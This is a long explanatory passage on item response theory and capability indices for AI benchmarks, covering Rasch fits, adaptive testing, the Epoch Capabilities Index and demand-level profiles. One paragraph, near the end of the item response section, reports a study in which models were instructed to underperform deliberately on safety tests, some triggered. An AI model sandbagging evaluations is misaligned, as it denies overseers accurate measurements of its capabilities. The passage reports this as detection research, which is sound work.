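As an example of step 2, suppose a model attempts three Rasch items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and solves two of them. The best estimate of its ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers is also two. At an ability of 0.8, the probabilities of solving the three items are about 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 0.8.

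If the model had solved all three items, the method would give no finite estimate, because a higher ability would always fit better. An item that no model solves causes the same problem, and Bulut's data had 27 of these among its 500 tasks. Many programs avoid infinite estimates by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme values towards the average. Takayama and Shimizu note that the alternating procedure can also settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

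### How precise is an ability estimate?

Suppose the item parameters are already known. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood, as ability changes, is

Σ *a*(*y* − *P*),

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the items. The best estimate is the ability at which this slope is zero. If the likelihood has a sharp peak there, nearby abilities fit the answers much worse and the estimate is precise. If the peak is flat, many abilities fit almost equally well. The sharpness of the peak is the Fisher information, which we get by differentiating the slope and reversing the sign:

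*I*(θ) = Σ *a*² *P*(1 − *P*).

The standard error of the ability is approximately 1/√*I*(θ).

The term *P*(1 − *P*) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of solving the item. If 100 items have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, each contributes 0.25, so the information is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2 units. If the items instead all have a difficulty 4 units below the model's ability, the chance of success on each is 98.2% and each contributes only about 0.0177, so the information is about 1.77 and the standard error is about 0.75 units.

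| Units by which ability exceeds difficulty | Expected score | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | about 130 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | about 240 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | about 550 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | about 1,420 |

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models get nearly everything right, is therefore a poor way to compare them. The approximation also becomes unreliable. In the bottom row of the table, the model has about a 16% chance of answering all 100 items correctly, and if it does, the likelihood has no peak.

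Items with higher discrimination give a more precise estimate only if their difficulty is close to the model's ability. With a discrimination of 2, just 25 items at the model's ability give a standard error of 0.2. But 100 such items that are 4 units too easy give an error of about 2.7, compared with 0.75 if their discrimination were 1. Guessing also reduces precision, especially on hard items. If the guessing parameter *c* is 0.25 and the discrimination is 1, the error from 100 items is 0.26 when difficulty equals ability and about 3.3 when the items are 4 units too hard.

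The formula leaves out some sources of error. It treats the item parameters as known, although they are estimates too, and it assumes that the curve is correct. It also covers only the chance variation in one set of answers, not differences between runs. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut predicted the abilities of 24 agent runs from other runs with the same model and scaffold names, and the 95% intervals contained the run's ability only 58% of the time. Some of the runs probably differed in ways the names did not show, such as the scaffold version or the number of attempts.

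### What more answers cannot determine

An item response model has no natural zero, so an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty keeps the gaps between them the same and changes no prediction. The unit is also arbitrary in the two-parameter model, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations changes no prediction either. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

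Evaluators usually choose the zero and unit of the ability scale by convention. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and gave a reference group of models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each subject. A model with an ability of 1 in both law and algebra is one standard deviation above the group's average in each, but it may not be equally good at both. These abilities therefore cannot show how even a model's skills are across subjects.

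Even the spacing of the scale is a choice. Let *A* = *e*^θ and *B* = *e*^*b*. The Rasch formula then becomes

*P* = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

and gives exactly the same predictions. But three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If a developer released them a year apart, progress would look steady on the original scale and accelerating on the new one. Any other stretch that preserves the order would work too, as long as the curve changes to match. An item response score is therefore an interval scale only if everybody agrees to keep the same curve.

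With several abilities, the axes are arbitrary as well. A common version of the model replaces θ − *b* with

*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + *z*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the abilities, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the weights that the item gives to them, and *z* sets how easy the item is. Suppose a model has abilities (3, 1) and an item has weights (1, 0). The weighted sum is 3. If we rotate both sets of axes by 45 degrees, the abilities become (2.83, −1.41) and the weights become (0.71, −0.71), but the sum is still 3. The answers cannot show which pair of numbers describes the model's "real" abilities, and so they cannot determine a capability volume either.

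Researchers usually pick a rotation that makes the axes easy to interpret, as *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does. They then have to name the axes. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found three broad dimensions and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They acknowledge that these names are their own summaries and need more validation.

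Correlations between the answers to different items provide evidence about how many abilities a test requires. In an exploratory analysis of these correlations, Takayama and Shimizu found that a single component accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. A single ability therefore summarizes the psychology answers much better than the algebra answers.

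### When the test-takers are AI models

Human examinations often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of items and far fewer models. Having few models makes the estimates of item difficulty less precise, because their precision depends mainly on the number of test-takers. The precision of an ability estimate depends mainly on the number of items. In the best case for the Rasch model, in which every test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty is 2/√*N* for *N* test-takers. This is 0.37 for 30 models and 0.04 for 3,000. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add an independent test-taker.

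Many models are also related. Developers often build new models by training existing ones further, and such relatives may fail the same items for the same reasons. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. If models come in families of *m*, and the deviations of family members on an item have a correlation of *r*, then *N* models are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

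independent ones. With 50 families of 20 models each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 models would be worth about 95.

There is some evidence of such family patterns. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU's high school government and politics questions. Many models derived from those of the French company Mistral formed a separate branch. The branches almost merged when the researchers weighted the items by discrimination. They caution that this merging necessarily follows from how the method calculates ability, so it isn't evidence that the families perform alike.

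Models' abilities may not follow a bell curve. A table of results might contain a group of weak models, a group of strong models and none in between. If every strong model solves an item and every weak one fails it, the item's difficulty could lie almost anywhere between the two groups' abilities. Li and colleagues removed the weakest 0.1% of models from their data, partly to bring the distribution closer to a bell curve and partly because near-zero scores made the fit unstable.

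Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulated data, for which the true abilities and item parameters are known. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and covered 18,000 conditions, with three item response models and four methods of fitting them. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well, and they advise researchers to simulate data from their own fitted model to check whether the method recovers the right values.

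Bulut followed this advice with 160 simulated leaderboards, each with 15 models and 6 scaffolds in various combinations. The estimated task difficulties had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true values, and the estimated abilities of the simulated runs had a correlation of 0.99. These results look more encouraging than the earlier one but are compatible with it, because Bulut's method needs only a difficulty for each task and no discrimination, and the simulated abilities followed the bell curves that the method assumes.

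### More information from each model, and faster fitting

When new models are scarce, researchers can try to get more information from each one. Some language models output a probability for each answer option. The usual right-or-wrong scoring gives a 1 both to a model that assigns the right option a probability of 0.6 and to one that assigns it 0.99. Takayama and Shimizu instead use the probability itself, as a "fractional response", and combine it with right-or-wrong scores from models that do not output probabilities.

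In their simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. But adding right-or-wrong answers to a sample of 100 models with fractional responses at first made the estimates less precise, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how much less noisy the fractional responses are than the right-or-wrong answers. The researchers chose that difference for the simulation and did not estimate it from real models.

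In the real data, Takayama and Shimizu had probabilities for 22 models from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers for the same models from another. The right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring, since a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 gets full credit if it only has to choose an option. Some reasoning models work through a problem before answering and so have no direct probability for each option. The method can include these models only through their right-or-wrong answers.

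Speed is an easier problem. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) replace the difficult function the software must minimise with a simple quadratic. The quadratic touches the original function at the current estimate and is never below it, so any step that lowers the quadratic also lowers the original. They repeat this from each new estimate until the estimates settle. On six benchmarks with 2,211 models, their method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. A standard program for item response models failed to converge on four of the six.

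Qu and colleagues also guarantee that the answers determine the rank order of the parameters, a limited form of identifiability. As stated, the guarantee seems too strong for one parameter, the "easiness" of an item. They describe each item by a discrimination and an easiness, the logarithm of the odds that a model with an ability of zero succeeds. Moving the zero of the ability scale can change which item is easier in this sense. Suppose one item has a discrimination of 1 and an easiness of 0.5, and another has a discrimination of 2 and an easiness of 0. If we subtract 1 from every ability, the easiness values have to become 1.5 and 2 to keep the predictions the same, which reverses their order. The order of the abilities does not change. Faster software makes larger tables practical to use, but it does not add information to a given table.

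### Choosing the next question

Because items far from a model's ability provide little information, an evaluator can save effort by choosing items to suit the model. This is adaptive testing. Li and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0 and give the model an item of about that difficulty.
2. Update the estimate after the answer.
3. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at the new estimate.
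4. Pick one of the five most informative items at random and give it to the model.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with at least 30 and at most 500 items.

If abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a right answer to a Rasch item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to about 0.4, so the next item should have a difficulty near 0.4. The random choice in step 4 keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of item. Limiting how often an item appears also matters for security, because an item no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among test-takers.

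On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 items, Li and colleagues estimated ability using an average of 41 items. Their estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157 units. Bulut replayed adaptive tests on coding agents' recorded results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the method on several individual safety benchmarks.

| Study | Test | Adaptive items | Share of full test | Agreement with full test |
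|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HellaSwag | 41 | 0.7% | Mean error of 0.157 units |
| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 5% | Correlation of 0.98 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Individual safety benchmarks | About 10 | 1–3% | Rank correlation of 0.92–0.94 |

The high correlations overstate the importance of adaptive selection. In Bulut's data, 25 tasks chosen at random reached a correlation of 0.95, because the runs ranged from almost no tasks solved to 79%. The gain was clearer in percentage points. When estimating the share of all 500 tasks that a run would solve, the adaptive test had an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.8 for random tasks scored with the item response model and 7.0 for the plain percentage solved in the random sample.

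A short test is also too imprecise to separate models of similar ability. Even if every task's difficulty exactly matched the run's ability, 25 Rasch items would give a standard error of 0.4, whereas Bulut reports a median of 0.14 for all 500 tasks. Adaptive testing cannot fix a saturated benchmark, because it can only select from existing items.

All of these studies measure success by how closely a short test matches the full test's result, so even a perfect match would reproduce any bias in the full test. Adaptive testing reduces the number of items needed for an estimate, but it does not broaden the range of tasks the benchmark covers.

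### Does ability depend on who else takes the test?

Voudouris and colleagues object that abilities estimated in this way depend on the population of models in the table. If an evaluator adds stronger models or removes weaker ones, the estimates can change, even though a system's capability cannot depend on which other systems the evaluator tested. They consider this a particular risk in AI, where populations are small and the models closely resemble one another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) raises the same problem.

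Some of this dependence is harmless. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the evaluator adds a fourth with an ability of 4. If the software resets the average to 0, the abilities become −2, −1, 0 and 3, but the gaps between the models stay the same. The evaluator can prevent this shift by using a fixed group of items or reference models to set the zero.

Defenders of the Rasch model have a stronger reply, which Truong and Koyejo explain under the name "specific objectivity". If two models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂, the ratio of their odds of success on any item is

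*e*^(θ₁ − θ₂).

The item's difficulty cancels out when two models are compared, so a model that is one unit higher in ability than another has 2.7 times its odds of success on every item, whichever other models are in the table. Likewise, the comparison between two items does not depend on which models attempt them.

This reply works only if the Rasch model holds for all the AI models. Suppose item X is easier than item Y for one family of models and harder for another. Which item the fit estimates to be easier will then depend on the mix of models in the table. This dependence does not affect the Rasch ranking of the models when they all answer every item, because that ranking always follows the total scores. It can affect the result of an adaptive test, where different models answer different items. In the two-parameter model it can also change the ranking on the full test, because the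 item weights depend on the population of models.

Li and colleagues tested how large this problem is in practice by applying item parameters estimated from some model families to others, and from older models to newer ones. They report that the parameters transferred "reasonably well". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are more cautious and expect future models to need new calibration. Stanford University's online textbook on AI measurement also lists outdated difficulty estimates among the field's unsolved problems.

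Voudouris and colleagues' second objection, which is harder to answer, is that in most AI applications a high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and a high ability means only that a system solved items that others failed. We cannot tell from either number why the systems succeeded or failed. Two items of equal difficulty may require entirely different skills, and the estimates do not show how to write a new item of a given difficulty.

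The method also cannot always distinguish low ability from deliberate underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to do badly on safety tests. They detected 90% of runs in which a model underperformed only on certain categories of question, and 97% of runs in which it did so in response to a trigger, with a false alarm rate of 10%. In these runs, the pattern of answers was often unusual for the model's overall ability. A model that did worse on everything looked like a model with a different ability, so the researchers had to compare its new estimate with its earlier record, which detected 84% of those runs.

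Voudouris and colleagues concede that these limits are not inherent to item response theory. Psychologists who study working memory, for example, can predict from theory which distractions will make a list harder to remember, so they can explain an item's difficulty without relying on the scores. AI evaluators can similarly add task features to the model, as Bulut did with the software project each task came from. The project explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty, so the scale still depended almost entirely on which runs had solved which tasks.

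## Indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026, and models released years apart often have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks, puts such models on one scale by fitting an item response model to scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

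### How the index links models and benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's estimated ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter curve from the previous section, with a benchmark in place of an item and a score between 0 and 1 in place of a right or wrong answer.

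The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

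Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that were tested on several benchmarks. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. An early model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 50% on the new one, so each model's ability equals its benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its ability is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. The recent model's ability is therefore 20 points higher than the early model's.

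An error in the linking model's scores would also affect this comparison. If the model had memorised some of the old benchmark's answers and scored 88% on it, the estimated gap between the benchmarks would grow to 30 points, and so would the recent model's lead. In the real index many models link the benchmarks, so one unusual score matters less. But if most of the linking models had seen the old benchmark in training, adding more such models would not remove the error.

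### How it sets the scale and the intervals

Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method. The software starts with a wide range of possible values and draws many complete sets of them. Sets that explain the benchmark scores better appear more often. A model's published score is its average ability across these sets, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

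The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If scores on a benchmark typically deviate from the expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, the formula gives a typical deviation of 6 points when it is 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

Since the zero and unit are arbitrary, Epoch AI rescales each draw so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. One point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because their scores are fixed, neither has an interval, and uncertainty about their abilities is included in the other models' intervals instead.

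The intervals are probably also too narrow because the method assumes local independence between benchmarks, but a model that is unusually good at mathematics may beat its expected score on every mathematics benchmark. The intervals also do not account for the choice of benchmarks or for developers who train models to do well on them. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can overestimate models trained this way. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

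### Recent scores

The table gives some of the scores Epoch AI calculated from data dated 1 September 2026. The scores' intervals come from the bootstrap, an earlier method that refits the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of the data.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
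| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top four models are within 1.5 points of one another, and each one's interval contains the other three scores, so their order is uncertain. But overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, because part of the error is common to both scores. For example, a different estimate of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would move all four scores in the same direction.

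More recent models have passed these scores. Lee reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, led the index when Hong (2026) tested them on Epoch AI's own work, but neither met the organisation's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

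A model's score can change even if the model has not, because all scores are refitted together whenever a new result is added. Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, had a score of 119.1 and an interval of 94.0 to 125.1 in an earlier table from Epoch AI. By September 2026, its score was 122.6 and its interval had narrowed to 117.3 to 125.6.

### Has progress become faster?

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and estimated that the rate rose by 90% in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in the time horizons that the research organisation METR derives from human working time.

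Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted later results, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. They mainly compared errors over the following six months. Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics questions. The best fit across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

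The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because software can check their answers. Faster progress in these areas does not necessarily mean faster progress at other work.

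In the September 2026 data, the leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. The reasoning line also started about 4.7 points above the older line in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. The date and cause of the change are less certain. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the two lines did, and developers began using both more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months.

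Epoch AI also uses the index to estimate how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are behind closed ones. It puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year, however, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four. Part of the reason for the difference may be that scores jump when companies release models. The true gap might be larger, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

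### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted the index for its own use. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models were tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

Anthropic used it to check whether the pace of its own progress had changed. A line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was about 1 point above it, within the margin of error.

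The size of the apparent acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Claude Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure covers only about two months, so it depends heavily on Mythos Preview and its announcement date. If Anthropic had announced it a month later, the rate would have been about a third lower. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually strong, but poor evidence of a lasting increase in the growth rate.

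### Is one number enough?

The case for a single index is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

But benchmark scores can be strongly correlated without a single underlying ability. Vocabulary and shoe size are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age. Likewise, if larger language models are better at both arithmetic and translation, the two scores will be correlated across models of different sizes, even if they are unrelated among models of the same size.

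Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied this possibility using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, including the separate tasks of a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The thesis compares three statistical models:

- A latent factor model explains the scores by a few hidden abilities and ignores the size of the language models.
- An observational scaling law compresses the scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict results on other tasks, without separating ability from measurement error.
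- Kearns's "structured capabilities model" lets size influence the abilities, and lets the abilities influence the scores with some error.

The latent factor model produced a dominant factor that appeared to reflect mostly model size. Kearns's model removed this factor and scored better on measures of fit that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than the scaling law did.

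This weakens the inference from correlated scores to a general ability. A single index can still be useful, because one that mostly reflects model size may still rank models correctly. The ECI uses no information about size or training compute, so it cannot separate their effects from those of anything else that raises scores across benchmarks.

There is also direct evidence of a second dimension. An Epoch AI analysis described benchmark scores as general capability plus "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models. Scores for separate fields show similar differences. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A software company might reasonably prefer Claude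 Fable 5.1, even though GPT-6 Astra has the higher general score.

Adding people to the table makes the differences much larger. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups.

In the summer of 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities and included several groups of people as test-takers. Each ability has a positive weight in each benchmark, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as fixing software), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

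This result depended on assumptions as well as data. Only about 6% of the table was filled, with an average of about six scores per test-taker, and without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. The researchers first required that groups such as domain experts be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, but the runs still split between two solutions. They then added a weaker assumption, that each new model in a family tends to improve on the previous one. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the same four abilities, though four runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities.

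The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index, by about 1,000 ± 33 on a measure of predictive accuracy. It beat a version without the two assumptions by only 107 ± 18, so most of the gain came from the extra abilities. This is good evidence that one number cannot describe people and AI models together. It is weaker evidence about how many dimensions separate AI models from one another, because much of the need for extra abilities comes from the human results.

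The leading models' profiles also cannot show whether developers improved some abilities at the expense of others. Nobody had run these models on the benchmarks that best define legacy QA, so their legacy QA estimates came mostly from the assumption that newer models in a family are better.

For measuring breadth, even a perfectly precise ECI would leave out the evenness of a model's skills.

### An index with fixed weights

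The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, uses weights that its designers chose. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced these weights for version 5 on 27 October 2026:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
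| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These weights are a task distribution that anyone can inspect and dispute. In the ECI, a benchmark's influence depends on its slope, its noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's ability. This suits estimating a common ability, but a benchmark that separates models well can count heavily even if few people need the skill it tests.

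Fixed weights still influence which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Opus was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode, and Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. These differences cancel out because the two tests have equal weight. If the designers had moved 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained about 1 point on Opus and tied with it. Opus came first on three of the nine tests, Astra on two, and four other models on one each.

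Changing the tests had a larger effect. The gap between the best closed model and the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. (Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights.) Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53 for GPT-6 Astra in September, and the model scored 57 on version 5. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

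The new version of CritPt, a physics test, shows how such a gap can widen. It leaves out 30 of the original 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could solve all 30 removed questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 69%, a gap of about 15 points. The harder test separates the models better, but the wider gap does not mean either model has changed.

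### Are equal differences equally large?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. According to its FAQ, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things that people care about may not rise at the same steady rate. The claim of linearity is stronger than the data can support, because the spacing of an item response scale depends on the choice of curve.

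Using many benchmarks helps measure the distances between models only if the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. On each benchmark, whether it contains science questions or software repairs, an improvement from 50% to 73% must then represent as much progress as one from 88% to 95%. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores can establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

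The Rasch model avoids part of this problem, because equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. But these are only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A student could have twice another's odds of spelling any given word correctly without being twice as good a writer. Similarly, chess ratings measure the odds of winning, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Either may be exact for that purpose without being proportional to general capability.

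Comparing the ECI with time horizons shows how much the choice of scale matters. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, a steady gain of 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven each year. The same models, in the same order, would form a straight line on a graph of ECI scores and an ever steeper curve on a graph of time horizons.

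| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale that preserves order? |
|---|---|
| One model ranks above another | Yes |
| Open-weight models matched an earlier closed model's score after four months | Yes |
| A model should score 59% on WeirdML | Yes, after conversion back to a benchmark score |
| One gain in capability was twice as large as another | No |
| Progress in capability accelerated from 6 to 14 points a year | No |

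The claims that survive can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a poor choice of benchmarks or too few scores.

Benchmark design may also have contributed to the apparent acceleration. Designers try to write tests that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. A shift towards tests that suit reasoning models could make progress look faster. The fit can separate a change in the benchmarks from a change in the models only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same kind of curve. WeirdML's shallow slope and lack of acceleration are consistent with an effect of benchmark design, but also with Epoch AI's explanation that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's conditions.

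Several measures accelerated at about the same time, which is some evidence of a real change. However, the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, and METR's tasks also combine short, simple items with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. The same change in test design could therefore affect all three measures.

Another reply is that reasonable alternative curves would change the details more than the overall picture. If every model's ECI is replaced with its rank, the ranks correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores, and the two graphs look much the same. But this comparison also shows that a smooth graph proves little. If a company released ten small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise ten times as far with no extra progress in capability.

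The index can also be useful for forecasting its own future scores. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data as of 1 September 2026, predicted a score of 165.6 for a leading model released on 10 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.2 to 171.2. GPT-6 Astra, released at about that time, scored 166. This result supports using the index for such forecasts, but it does not establish that each point represents the same amount of capability.

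The history of temperature measurement suggests that a better scale may be possible. Early thermometers also disagreed, because different liquids expand at different rates, and physicists eventually found a scale that did not depend on the liquid. But they had a theory of heat, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability. For now, an evaluator can avoid some of the problem by converting a gain on the index back into benchmark scores. For example, a rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI corresponds to an expected gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

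## Tests annotated by the abilities each item demands

Item response models infer difficulty from results, so an item counts as hard if many systems failed it. Evaluators can instead rate each item in advance for how much reasoning, knowledge and so on it requires, and then find the level at which a system starts to fail. The best-developed method of this kind is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026.

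A demand level rates how much of one ability an item requires. ADeLe has 18 demand scales and estimates a system's ability on each, producing a capability profile instead of a single number. The estimates use only that system's answers, so they don't change when other systems are added to the comparison, as item response estimates can.

### The scales and their levels

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
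| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person needs) |

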